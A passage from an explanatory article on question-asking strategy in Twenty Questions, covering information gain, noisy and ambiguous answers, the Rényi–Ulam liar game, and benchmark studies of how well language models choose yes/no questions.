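4. The program scores every question and adds up the scores along each path. It then averages the totals, weighting each answer by its probability and all follow-up questions equally.
5. It asks the opening question with the highest average.

A question's score is its expected information gain divided by 1 + |p − (1 − p)|/λ, where p is the probability of a yes and λ is a setting of the program, unrelated to Nowak's λ. The division penalizes uneven splits more heavily than information gain alone does. For example, a 25/75 split has an expected gain of 0.81 bits, but its score is 0.54 when λ is 1.

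Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, a list of 111 common objects and twenty questions to find the target. When the model simply wrote its next question, it found 50.5% of the targets. With Uncertainty of Thoughts, it found 71.2%. On a troubleshooting task with 153 possible faults, success rose from 43.7% to 67.3%. Across five models and five sets of candidates, the average relative improvement was 38.1%, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 69%.

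Seven even splits are enough to identify any one of 111 objects, yet the program failed to find 29% of them with twenty questions. Its questions must have split the candidates very unevenly, or mistakes in sorting and answering must have eliminated the target.

Much of the improvement may come from keeping an explicit candidate set and scoring the splits, rather than from planning ahead. A version that looked only one question ahead already performed well, and success rose gradually as the researchers extended the tree to three levels, where they stopped because of the cost.

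Hu and colleagues weight all follow-up questions equally, even though the questioner will be able to pick the best one. When they counted only the highest-scoring follow-up instead, GPT-4's success on the common objects fell from 71.2% to 63.7%, possibly because the highest scores are often the ones that sorting mistakes have inflated.

### Choosing questions at random

In their experiments, Hu and colleagues treated all candidates as equally likely. In *Game of Thought*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) instead assumed an opponent who picks the target that will take longest to find. This opponent has to choose a target before the first question and keep it, unlike the adversary who plays without one. The questioner can exploit that commitment by choosing questions at random.

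Cui and colleagues illustrate this with three items and three questions. *Oppenheimer* counts as both a film and a person.

| Item | Is it related to codes? | Is it a movie? | Is it a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | no | yes | yes |
| Alan Turing | yes | no | yes |
| A Beautiful Mind | yes | yes | no |

If the questioner always starts by asking about codes, the opponent can avoid Oppenheimer, and the game takes two questions. If the questioner picks the first question at random, that question has a one-in-three chance of singling out the target, whichever item the opponent chose, so the expected number of questions falls to 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3. The questioner can't do better if the opponent also chooses at random. An adversary who has not committed to an item can still force two questions every time by answering yes to the first.

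Guessing single items in a random order helps in the same way. With eight animals, it lowers the worst expected number of questions from seven to 4.4.

Random choice doesn't help with every set of questions. If the first question has to be about codes or movies, the opponent can pick *A Beautiful Mind*, and the game always takes two questions.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The questioner's equilibrium strategy in this game minimizes the expected number of questions against the worst choice of target. Calculating it exactly requires building the whole tree of possible games, which took five to six hours for just 25 items, mostly spent waiting for the language model.

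Game of Thought therefore builds a small tree at each turn:

1. The model writes three possible questions and sorts the candidates for each, as in Uncertainty of Thoughts. It continues to a depth of three questions.
2. Where the tree stops with several candidates left, the program estimates the remaining number of questions as log₂ of the number of candidates. This is optimistic, because it assumes even splits from then on.
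3. The program treats the tree as a game against an opponent who may pick any remaining candidate. It solves the game approximately with counterfactual regret minimization, a method also used in poker programs. The method plays the game over and over, shifting probability towards choices that would have done better.
4. The solution gives a probability for each of the three opening questions. The program draws one accordingly, asks it, removes the candidates that don't fit the answer, and builds a new tree.

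Letting the opponent choose again at every turn guards against a plan that does well for some remaining candidates by doing worse for others.

### How far the results are from log₂ n

Cui and colleagues tested the program with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and Qwen 2.5 72B, a 2024 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They ran every method on every possible target and recorded each method's worst result. Under direct prompting, the model wrote its next question without any other steps. In this test its prompt included the candidates, but nothing scored how its questions would split them.

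The table gives the number of questions for the worst target. The figures in brackets are the differences between that number and log₂ n, calculated from the size n of each candidate set.

| Candidates | log₂ n | Game of Thought, GPT-4.1 | Uncertainty of Thoughts, GPT-4.1 | Direct prompting, GPT-4.1 | Game of Thought, Qwen | Uncertainty of Thoughts, Qwen | Direct prompting, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
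| 136 common items | 7.1 | 10.2 (3.1) | 11 (3.9) | 13.8 (6.7) | 10.0 (2.9) | 11 (3.9) | 12.7 (5.6) |
| 128 items, mostly animals and dishes | 7.0 | 11.8 (4.8) | 13 (6.0) | 16.2 (9.2) | 10.8 (3.8) | 12 (5.0) | 19.2 (12.2) |
| 25 cat and dog breeds | 4.6 | 7.4 (2.8) | 9 (4.4) | 7.8 (3.2) | 6.6 (2.0) | 8 (3.4) | 8.0 (3.4) |
| 100 diseases | 6.6 | 12.2 (5.6) | 13 (6.4) | 16.8 (10.2) | 10.5 (3.9) | 12 (5.4) | 12.4 (5.8) |
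| 59 car faults | 5.9 | 7.9 (2.0) | 9 (3.1) | 12.7 (6.8) | 7.5 (1.6) | 9 (3.1) | 10.7 (4.8) |

Game of Thought has the lowest number of questions in every comparison. Half of its ten results are more than three questions above log₂ n, as are all the results for the other two methods, although Cui and colleagues describe the gap as around two to three turns for all the methods. Some of the gap for Uncertainty of Thoughts is unavoidable, because it makes no random choices, so its worst case is a whole number of questions. For 136 items, log₂ n is about 7.1, but the worst case can't be below eight.

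For Game of Thought, the researchers averaged ten games for each target, and the table shows the highest of these averages, so a single game can take longer. With GPT-4.1 and the common items, Game of Thought averages 10.2 questions for its worst target, but some of its games may have taken 12, while Uncertainty of Thoughts never takes more than 11. Someone with a strict limit on questions would also need to know the length of the longest game.

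Uneven questions account for much of the gap between log₂ n and the number of questions a method needs. Cui and colleagues ran a simulation with 136 items in which every question split the candidates at random in a fixed ratio. With 40/60 splits, Uncertainty of Thoughts needed 10 questions in the worst case and Game of Thought needed 8.8. With 25/75 splits, they needed 15 and 11.6.

Limited planning may account for some of the rest. For the 25 breeds, the researchers also let both programs plan to the end of the game. With GPT-4.1, Game of Thought's worst average fell from 7.4 to 5.64, only one question above log₂ n, and that of Uncertainty of Thoughts fell from 9 to 8. The comparison isn't exact, because in the full-length version the researchers also discarded questions that removed no candidates.

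Just giving the model a choice of questions achieved much less. When GPT-4.1 picked from three candidate questions without a calculation, its worst case was 12.9 questions for the common items and 16.2 for the diseases, slightly better than direct prompting. For the breeds, its worst case was 9.3 questions, compared with 7.8 for direct prompting.

All these tests assumed perfect answers. The researchers answered the questions using the model's saved sorting of the candidates, so an answer could never contradict the sorting.

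### Artificial questions

Anyone with a written list can split it evenly by reading out half the names and asking whether the answer is among them. The questioner can also ask whether the name starts with a letter from A to M, as the contestants on Polish television reportedly did. It is harder to find an even split that the answerer can easily understand and answer.

Cui and colleagues ran into this problem when they used a prompt from Hu and colleagues that told the model to split the items as evenly as possible. GPT-4.1 sometimes asked whether an item's name was longer than seven characters, whether a breed's name was a single word, or whether a name began with A to M. Cui and colleagues therefore told the models to avoid unnatural questions for their main results.

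This restriction made the searches longer. With GPT-4.1 and the 128 items, the worst case rose from 9.2 to 11.8 questions for Game of Thought, from 10 to 13 for Uncertainty of Thoughts, and from 12.9 to 16.2 for direct prompting. The loss of spelling questions may not explain the whole increase, because the natural prompt also left out the instruction to split evenly.

Questions about names depend on the answerer knowing which name is on the list. A player thinking of a sofa can't safely answer a question about its first letter if the list might call it a couch. In diagnosis the problem is worse, because the patient doesn't know the name of the disease. A doctor who asks about its first letter learns nothing, even if the question splits the list evenly.

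Dasgupta mentions a similar problem in active learning, where a program chooses which examples a person should label. Programs that invent their own examples can produce ones so unnatural that they bewilder people. He therefore considered only programs that choose from real examples.

Telling a model to act as a doctor reduces the problem but may not remove it. GPT-4.1 asked sensible questions, such as whether the main symptom affected the skin, but it also asked whether the disease was "primarily associated with an infection or inflammation", which many patients couldn't answer. Cui and colleagues suggest that a doctor could use such a question as a mental checklist or replace it with a diagnostic test, though a test may cost far more than a question.

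### Items of unequal importance

A slow search matters more for some targets than for others. A doctor may accept a few extra questions before identifying a mild rash if that means recognizing a heart attack sooner. Cui and colleagues account for this by giving each item a weight and multiplying the number of questions needed to find it by that weight.

In their three-item example, suppose Oppenheimer has a weight of 3 and the other two items have a weight of 2. If the questioner picks the first question evenly at random, the expected cost for Oppenheimer is 3 × 5/3 = 5. Asking about codes first three-quarters of the time, and each of the other questions one-eighth of the time, gives:

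- Oppenheimer: 3 × (3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2) = 3.75
- Either of the others: 2 × (1/8 × 1 + 7/8 × 2) = 3.75

The opponent now has nothing to gain from choosing one item over another, and the worst expected cost has fallen from 5 to 3.75.

Weights are easier to handle when the goal is to keep the weighted number of questions low on average, rather than to protect against an opponent. The questioner can multiply each candidate's probability by its weight, rescale the results to add up to 1, and apply Huffman's method or the one-step rule to them as before. For example, suppose eight diseases are equally likely, but a serious one has a weight of 7 and the others each have a weight of 1. The serious disease gets an adjusted probability of 7/14, so asking about it directly is an even split.

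To test Game of Thought with weights, the researchers had another language model rate the severity of the diseases and car faults from 1 to 10, and drew random weights for the common items and the breeds. The worst weighted cost was 16% to 34% lower with Game of Thought than with Uncertainty of Thoughts. Part of this advantage was expected, because Uncertainty of Thoughts does not use the weights when it scores questions.

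In another test with the 25 breeds, one breed had a weight of 100 and all the others a weight of 1. The best opening question is whether the target is the heavily weighted breed. Game of Thought consistently chose that question when the researchers added it to the options by hand. Without it, the results were much worse, because the program can choose only from questions the model wrote.

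## Wrong, vague and ambiguous answers

A consistency filter removes every candidate that contradicts an answer. It never brings a candidate back, so one wrong answer removes the target for good.

If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the target survives twenty answers with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Even with a 1% error rate, the filter removes the target in about 18% of games with twenty answers.

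The questioner may never notice a wrong answer. In the game with eight animals and three questions, every combination of answers matches an animal. If the target is the otter and the answer about weight is wrong, the questioner confidently names the blue whale. If the questioner can ask extra questions, the answers may rule out every candidate, which reveals that something went wrong.

Cui and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to reproduce the results of Hu and colleagues, who used one copy of a model to sort the candidates and another to answer. The two copies often disagreed about the target, so the filter removed it and the game had to start again. These restarts greatly lengthened the worst games, so Cui and colleagues took their answers from the saved sorting.

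### A game with one lie

In 1961 the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi published a version of Barkochba in which some answers are wrong. Few people noticed it. The mathematician Stanisław Ulam later came up with the same idea and described it in his 1976 autobiography. In Ulam's version, one player thinks of a number between 1 and 1,000,000 and may lie once. Ulam asked how many yes/no questions the other player needs to find it. Mathematicians now call this the Rényi–Ulam game.

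Twenty questions are enough if nobody lies. A cautious questioner could ask each question twice, and a third time if the two answers differ. This method takes at most 41 questions, though a much shorter plan exists.

A counting argument gives the minimum. Let n be the number of candidates and q the number of questions. For any one target, the answerer can tell the truth throughout or lie at any one of the q questions, so q + 1 different series of answers are possible. Two targets can't share a series, because the questioner couldn't then tell them apart. There are only 2^q series in total, so

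n(q + 1) ≤ 2^q

If at most one answer may be wrong, a million candidates need 25 million different series of answers with 24 questions, but only about 16.8 million exist. With 25 questions they need 26 million, and about 33.6 million exist. The questioner therefore needs at least 25 questions.

The condition doesn't guarantee that a plan with 25 questions exists. Osthus and Watkinson (2007), in *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie*, recount that earlier work had narrowed the answer to 25 or 26 before Andrzej Pelc proved in 1987 that it is 25. Pelc also found the exact number for every n. For even n, it is the smallest q that meets the counting condition, and for odd n, the smallest q that meets a slightly stricter one, n(q + 1) ≤ 2^q − q + 1. With three candidates, for example, the counting condition would allow four questions, but the questioner needs five. With the eight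 animals, the questioner needs six questions instead of three.

Osthus and Watkinson also give a plan for Ulam's million:

1. Write each number with twenty binary digits and ask about the digits one by one. One number now fits all twenty answers, and twenty others fit all but one. Any other number would require at least two lies.
2. Five questions are left for these 21 numbers. Ask whether the target is in a group made up of the number that fits every answer and eleven of the others.
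3. If the answer is no, the eleven others drop out, because each now conflicts with two answers. Ten numbers remain, each in conflict with exactly one answer. Whichever is the target, the answerer has already used the lie, so four ordinary halving questions are enough.
4. If the answer is yes, the nine numbers outside the group drop out. Ask the same kind of question again, with four of the others in the group and then, if the answer is still yes, with one. If that answer is yes too, two numbers remain and the last two questions separate them. A no at any point leaves few enough numbers to halve in the questions that remain.

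If at most one answer can be a lie, the questioner needs only about five extra questions, because they also have to learn which answer was false, if any. With 25 questions there are 26 possibilities (any one answer was false, or none was), which amounts to 4.7 bits.

Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018), in *The entropy of lies*, extended the result to candidates with unequal probabilities. If the answerer may lie up to k times, the best plan takes roughly

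H + k × (p₁ log₂ log₂(1/p₁) + … + pₙ log₂ log₂(1/pₙ))

questions on average. A candidate with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) questions to find, and the logarithm of that number is roughly the cost of locating a lie among them. Lies about likely candidates are therefore cheaper to correct, because the search for those candidates is short and offers fewer places for a lie.

### Updating a belief

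Few real answerers can be relied on to make at most one mistake. A forgetful patient or an unreliable program makes errors at some rate, so a longer conversation will contain more of them. To allow for these errors, the questioner can lower the probability of a candidate that conflicts with an answer instead of ruling that candidate out.

To update the candidates' probabilities after an answer, the questioner needs an answer model, which gives the probability of each answer to a question if a particular candidate is the target. Statisticians call this probability the likelihood. Using Bayes' rule, the questioner multiplies each candidate's current probability by the likelihood of the received answer for that candidate, then divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1.

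Suppose the child who likes dogs gives a wrong answer one time in ten. The child is thinking of the dog but mishears "Does it feed in water?" and answers yes. For the otter and the salmon, a yes has probability 0.9, so each goes from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. For the other three animals, a yes has probability 0.1, so the dog goes from 0.4 to 0.04, and the cat and the horse each go from 0.2 to 0.02. Dividing each result by their total, 0.26, gives the second column of numbers in the table. The child answers the next two questions correctly.

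| Animal | At the start | After a yes to "Does it feed in water?" | After a yes to "Is it a mammal?" | After a yes to "Is it the dog?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Cat | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Horse | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Otter | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Salmon | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

A consistency filter would have discarded the dog after the first answer. Here the dog falls behind the otter and the salmon, then recovers. The filter is Bayes' rule with an assumed error rate of zero. It multiplies the probability of any candidate that conflicts with an answer by 0, and no later answer can raise it again.

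Nowak uses the same procedure to adapt the one-step rule to unreliable answers. The adapted rule multiplies a candidate's weight by 1 − β if the candidate agrees with the answer and by β if it conflicts, where β is a fixed number between 0 and one half. Because β is fixed, the questioner doesn't need to know the exact error rate of each question. If β is far below the true rate, the filter's weakness returns, because it takes many correct answers to undo one wrong one.

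### What an unreliable answer is worth

When answers are truthful, a question's expected information gain is the entropy of its answer, h(p). Wrong answers reduce the gain, and the general formula gives the size of the reduction.

Consider the target and the answer together. By Shannon's third requirement, we can calculate their joint uncertainty in two stages, in either order. If we take the target first, the total is the entropy of the target plus the average entropy of the answer once the target is known. If we take the answer first, it is the entropy of the answer plus the average entropy of the target once the answer is known. The two totals must be equal. Rearranging them gives

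expected information gain = entropy of the predicted answer − average entropy of the answer once the target is known

The first term on the right measures how unsure the questioner is about the answer. The second measures how unsure the questioner would still be about the answer after learning the target. If the answerer is truthful and the question is clear, the second term is zero, which leaves h(p).

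*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) recommends calculating a question's expected information gain from uncertainty about the answer, rather than uncertainty about the candidates, because it is easier to compute. There may be thousands of candidates but only two answers, and the program doesn't have to recalculate the candidates' probabilities for every possible answer to every question it considers.

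Suppose each answer is wrong with probability ε, whatever the target. Once the target is known, the remaining uncertainty about the answer is h(ε). If the question splits the probability evenly, yes and no are still equally likely, so the answer's entropy is 1 bit and the gain is 1 − h(ε). The last column of the table shows 20 bits divided by this gain, since 20 bits are enough to pick out one of about a million equally likely candidates.

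| Error rate | Bits gained from an even split | Approximate number of questions for 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 20 |
| 1% | 0.919 | 22 |
| 5% | 0.714 | 28 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 38 |
| 20% | 0.278 | 72 |
| 30% | 0.119 | 168 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

An error rate of 10% removes nearly half the information in the answers, because the questioner doesn't know which ones are wrong. At 50%, the answers carry no information. Above 50% they become useful again, and an answerer known to be wrong every time is as useful as one who is always right.

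Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman (2012) proved in *Twenty Questions with Noise* that the one-step rule is also the best long-term plan in an idealized version of this game. The target is a point in continuous space, and the questioner can ask about almost any region, so a question with the ideal split is always available. Unlike in the dog lover's game, an even split can't make later splits worse.

The best question doesn't always split the candidates evenly. Suppose a patient forgets half of the symptoms they have had but never invents one. A yes is then always true, but a no may be false. By the formula that Jedynak and colleagues give for this case, the best question has a true answer of yes with probability 0.4 and gains 0.322 bits. An even split gains 0.311 bits, so the questioner loses little by using one.

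Thirty-eight questions will often be too few at a 10% error rate. About four of the answers will be wrong on average, but an unlucky game may have seven wrong answers and need more questions to make up for them. The belief in any one candidate also never reaches exactly 1, so the questioner has to accept some risk δ of naming the wrong one. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives a minimum for the average number of questions when the candidates are in order and each question asks whether the target comes before a given point:

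(1 − δ) × log₂ n / (1 − h(ε)) + 2 log₂(1/δ) / ((1 − 2ε) log₂((1 − ε)/ε))

The second part is the number of extra questions needed to confirm the result. The formula is accurate only for large n. For 2²⁰ candidates, 10% errors and a 1% risk, it gives about 43 questions, including five to confirm the result. Cutting the risk to 0.1% adds about three questions.

Known plans come close to this minimum. *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021) describes plans that need log₂ n / (1 − h(ε)) questions plus a number that grows more slowly than log₂ n. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) proves a similar result for answerers who err more often in one direction than the other.

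### Asking the same question again

People who doubt an answer tend to repeat the question. Repeating works if the errors are independent, but it takes many questions. If 10% of answers are wrong, the majority of three answers is wrong 2.8% of the time. A questioner who asks each of twenty halving questions three times uses sixty questions, and all twenty majorities are right in only 57% of games.

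Asking new questions gives more information than repeating the same one. The majority of three answers to one even question gives 0.82 bits, while three different even questions give 1.59. Nowak calculated that with repetition and voting, the number of questions grows faster than log₂ n. A longer search needs more repeats of every question, because a single wrong majority makes the search fail. He found that updating the belief avoids this faster growth when the two conditions for his earlier limit hold.

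Repeating a question is useless if the answerer makes the same mistake every time. A player who believes that whales are fish will say so however often you ask. Golovin and Krause call this persistent noise, as opposed to independent noise, such as that of a measuring instrument. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) notes that when errors are independent, a questioner can repeat questions to reduce the problem to one without errors, and that researchers understand persistent errors much less well.

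Bayes' rule makes the questioner overconfident if they treat persistent errors as independent. At a 10% error rate, a yes makes each candidate that fits it nine times as likely relative to each one that doesn't. If the errors were independent, a second yes to the same question would raise this factor to 81 and a third to 729. If the answerer was bound to repeat the first answer, the factor should stay at nine.

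Because sampling is random, a language model can give different answers to the same question, so its repeated answers might seem independent. They often share the same error. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* tested this on legal documents:

- With the same prompt each time, one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave twelve identical answers for each of thirty test items, so voting could not change any decision.
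- Across three models, taking the majority of three answers changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most, even when the researchers varied the prompt.

Single answers were right about 80% of the time. If errors had been independent and equally likely on every item, a majority vote of three answers would have been right about 90% of the time.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which studied voting on competition mathematics, gives a formula for the number of independent votes that N correlated ones are worth:

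N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. When ρ is 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6, and no number of attempts can count as more than 3.3. Telling the model to use a different strategy on each attempt didn't solve the problem.

Agreement between a model's repeated answers is weak evidence that they are right. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same models with and without written reasoning before the answer. It found that when a model reasons first and is wrong, its repeated answers are more likely to be wrong in the same way.

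Asking a second model is better than asking the same one again, but the second model's errors aren't independent of the first's. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), different models tend to choose the same wrong answers, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. A questioner who suspects a mistake may do better to ask about a different property that separates the same candidates. If the answerer may be wrong about whether whales are mammals, asking whether the animal has gills could still tell a whale from a shark.

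### Even splits that carry no information

Some answers are unpredictable even when nobody makes a mistake. "Is it big?" has no agreed cutoff, so two careful people may answer differently for a horse. The general formula covers this case too, because the answer model can include any probability of a "yes" for each candidate.

Suppose four animals are equally likely. The table gives invented probabilities of a yes to three questions.

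| Question | Mouse | Otter | Horse | Blue whale | Entropy of the predicted answer | Average entropy once the target is known | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it heavier than a grown man? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Is it big? | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Is it lucky? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The questioner expects a yes half the time in all three cases, so each looks like an even split, but only the first divides the animals cleanly. In the last case, knowing the target would not make the answer any less uncertain, so by Bayes' rule the answer does not change the questioner's belief about the target.

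A program that forces every candidate into a yes group or a no group can't detect the difference. If it labels the mouse and the otter lucky and the other two animals unlucky, it will count an even split and score the question at a full bit. It will then discard two animals for no reason when it receives an answer.

Houlsby and colleagues describe the same failure in programs that choose which examples a person should label. A program that considers only how uncertain the next answer is may keep asking about the examples with the least reliable answers. They recommend choosing questions for which each candidate gives a confident prediction but the predictions differ.

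*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025), whose program scores questions with the full formula, illustrates the point with a game about famous people. The predicted answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, which falls to an average of 0.17 bits once the person is known, so the question's gain is 0.80 bits. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal starts with a similar entropy, 0.89 bits, but 0.88 bits remain even once the person is known, so the gain is 0.01 bits.

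The formula's usefulness depends on the accuracy of the answer model. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, give "Is it cute?" as an example of a question with no fixed answer for a given target. They use a separate, larger language model to estimate the probability of each answer for each candidate, and they don't round those probabilities to yes or no.

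### Ambiguity

"Is Titanic a ship?" has a definite answer once we know whether the item on the list is the vessel or the 1997 film. Cui and colleagues similarly note that a person can't pick up the Titanic with their hands but can pick up a DVD of *Titanic*. A player who answers with the film in mind has made no error and would give the same answers if asked again.

Treating the mismatch as random error doesn't help much. Random errors would tend to be scattered among correct answers, but one difference in meaning can affect many answers in the same game. Suppose the questioner has the ship in mind and the player has the film. The player says that it isn't a ship, that actors appear in it and that a person can hold a copy. All three answers conflict with the questioner's entry and, with an assumed error rate of 10%, make that entry 729 times less likely relative to a candidate that fits all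 three.

The simplest remedy is to list the ship and the film as separate candidates. Going from 136 candidates to 137 raises log₂ n only from 7.09 to 7.10. But whoever makes the list has to notice the double meaning first.

The question can also be ambiguous. "Is it light?" may be about weight or colour, so the questioner may sort the candidates by one while the answerer replies about the other. The questioner can fix this by rewording the question, for instance as "Does it weigh less than a brick?"

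### "Maybe" and "pass"

An answerer who can't honestly say yes or no may need a third reply. "Maybe" or "sometimes" describes the target, while "pass" or "don't know" describes the answerer, so the questioner should update the set of candidates differently for each.

If an answerer doesn't know the answer to one question in five, whatever the target, and the rules allow only yes and no, the answerer has to guess on those questions. Half the guesses will be wrong, so 10% of all answers will be wrong, and an even question gains 0.531 bits. If the answerer passes instead, the questioner loses those answers but can trust all the others, and the average gain is 0.8 bits. Finding one of a million candidates takes about 25 questions with passes and 38 with guesses. Jedynak and colleagues give the general result that the best question gains 1 − ε bits if the answerer passes with probability ε and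 is otherwise right.

A pass of this kind leaves the belief unchanged, because it is equally likely for every candidate. A "maybe" is usually more likely for some candidates than for others. Suppose the questioner asks the child who likes dogs, "Does it live in water?" The child says "maybe" with probability 0.8 if the target is the otter and 0.05 if it is any of the other four animals. By Bayes' rule, a "maybe" then raises the otter's probability from 0.1 to 0.64. Ignoring the reply would waste this information, and a program that had recorded the otter as a yes or a no might remove it by mistake.

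With three possible replies, a question can provide up to log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information. If the candidates were a horse, an otter and a salmon, one question could identify the animal if the answer was "no" for the horse, "maybe" for the otter and "yes" for the salmon. This works only if the questioner and the answerer agree on when "maybe" applies. An answerer who says "maybe" whenever there is the slightest doubt will say it for almost every animal, so the reply will carry little information.

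The label alone doesn't show what kind of reply it is. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on a version of Twenty Questions in which "pass" means the question is ambiguous for the target. Each question so divides the candidates into three groups, and a pass points to the third, much as "maybe" points to the otter.

Neither "maybe" nor "no" fully resolves an ambiguity like *Titanic*, which can mean the ship or the film. Asked "Is it a ship?", a player who sees both meanings can say "maybe", but the questioner then needs another question, such as "Do you mean the film?", to find out which one the player has in mind. A player who has thought only of the film will answer "no".

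## How well language models ask without help

Under direct prompting, no program lists the candidates, scores the splits or updates a belief, so a language model must do these things itself or skip them.

Researchers began testing how well language models ask yes/no questions soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *ChatGPT's Information Seeking Strategy* (2023), Bertolazzi and colleagues played Twenty Questions with GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and calculated the expected information gain of its questions. Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) note in *GuessingGame* that the model identified objects better when prompted to reason about their features. Zhang and colleagues (2024) improved models' play with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing well. Tests from 2025 and 2026 compare more models and show more clearly where their questioning goes wrong.

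### Forty cities

Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, used the world's 40 most populous cities as targets. Three language models took part in each game of their January 2026 study:

1. The questioner asked a yes/no question.
2. The answerer, which knew the city, replied and ended the game if the questioner had named it.
3. The discarder read the question and the answer and removed the cities that no longer fitted.

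Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model from 2025, was the answerer and the discarder in every game, while the questioner varied. Each of the 40 cities was the target three times per setting, for a total of 120 games of at most 30 questions each. In some settings the questioner received the list of remaining cities at every turn, while in the others it received only the conversation and never the list of 40 cities. Some questioners also wrote out their reasoning before each question.

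The averages in the table include lost games, which count as 30 questions.

| Questioner | Written reasoning | Games won, cities shown | Average questions, cities shown | Games won, cities hidden | Average questions, cities hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 100% | 9.3 | 81% | 18.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with extra training on word games | no | 100% | 9.6 | 78% | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 77% | 16.0 | 8% | 29.6 |
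| Qwen3-8B | yes | 100% | 8.9 | 94% | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | no | 100% | 8.0 | 10% | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | yes | 100% | 7.1 | 93% | 14.9 |

The entropy of 40 equally likely cities is 5.32 bits, and the best plan identifies the city in 5.4 questions on average. The questioner also had to name the city and hear a yes, which raises the lowest possible average to 5.8. When the cities were in view, the best model averaged 1.3 questions above that minimum. Guessing cities one by one would win 75% of games under the same limit, and the worst model, Qwen3-8B without written reasoning, won about that often.

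Hiding the cities made every questioner slower, but it hurt the Qwen models without written reasoning far more than the others. Qwen3-30B won 10% of games in its Instruct version and 93% in its Thinking version, though the two versions were trained separately, which may account for part of the difference. Qwen3-8B gives a cleaner comparison because it is one model with reasoning that can be switched on or off. Switching it on raised the success rate from 8% to 94%. But written reasoning isn't always necessary, since Llama 3.1 8B won 81% of games without it.

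The minimum of 5.8 questions doesn't apply when the list of cities is hidden. A questioner that considers 10,000 cities equally likely needs more than 13 questions even if each one halves the candidates, so an average of 15 may be a good result.

Uninformative questions don't seem to be the main reason Qwen3-8B fails without written reasoning. With the cities hidden, its questions removed 4.95 of the 5.32 bits of uncertainty on average, so the discarder usually had very few cities left. Yet the model named the right one in only 8% of games. The prompt's instruction to "avoid questions that reveal the specific target" may be part of the cause, since naming the target was the only way to win. It can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-30B Instruct won every game under the same instruction when it could see the cities.

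### Gain in hindsight

Pedrozo and colleagues measured realized gain, which is the entropy before a question minus the entropy after its answer. Unlike expected information gain, realized gain depends partly on luck. With 40 cities left, "Is it Tokyo?" has an expected gain of 0.17 bits, but its realized gain is 5.32 bits if the answer is yes and 0.04 if it is no.

Luck largely cancels out in averages over all 40 targets, but it distorts another of the study's results. The researchers extracted the questions that the reasoning models had considered at each turn and calculated how much information each would have gained in that game. With the cities in view, Qwen3-30B Thinking considered about six questions per turn and picked the one with the highest gain 26% of the time. This figure is a poor measure of judgement, because the question with the highest gain was often the one that would have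 been lucky for that target. The highest gain averaged 1.40 bits, while no yes/no question can have an expected gain above 1 bit. A questioner that halved the cities every time would also fall short of this standard.

The gains also depend on the discarder, a model with only eight billion parameters. It was instructed to remove a city only when the answer logically required it, and to remove nothing if in doubt. A good question would therefore score zero if the discarder couldn't tell which cities the answer ruled out. The discarder's mistakes also affected the next question when the questioner could see the remaining cities. Pedrozo and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs an answerer and a discarder with accurate knowledge.

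In *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026) avoided these problems by using a fixed table of candidates and traits. The model chose a trait to ask about, and the program looked up the answer and removed candidates without error. They also calculated the best possible strategy for the same table and counted how many more questions each model needed than that strategy. They tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, on tables of 25 and 100 candidates. The models made steady progress but asked questions that a better plan would have avoided.

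### Stopping too soon

A questioner with a list of candidates can stop when only one is left, but a questioner without a list has to judge whether it knows enough to stop. Huang and colleagues tested this judgement in August 2026 with MT-InfoSeek, a collection of 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge.

Each structured problem is missing a known number of facts, k, which is the smallest number sure to settle the answer whatever their values. In the researchers' example, an animal can swim and must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Here k is 3, because it may take answers about gills, eggs and feathers to identify the animal. Sometimes fewer are enough, since a yes to gills leaves only the shark.

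The logic problems are about a person called Alice. The model is given rules such as "if Alice is plain and proud, she is smart" and a few facts about her, and has to determine whether a statement about her is true. It can ask about one trait per turn and can answer at any point within ten turns.

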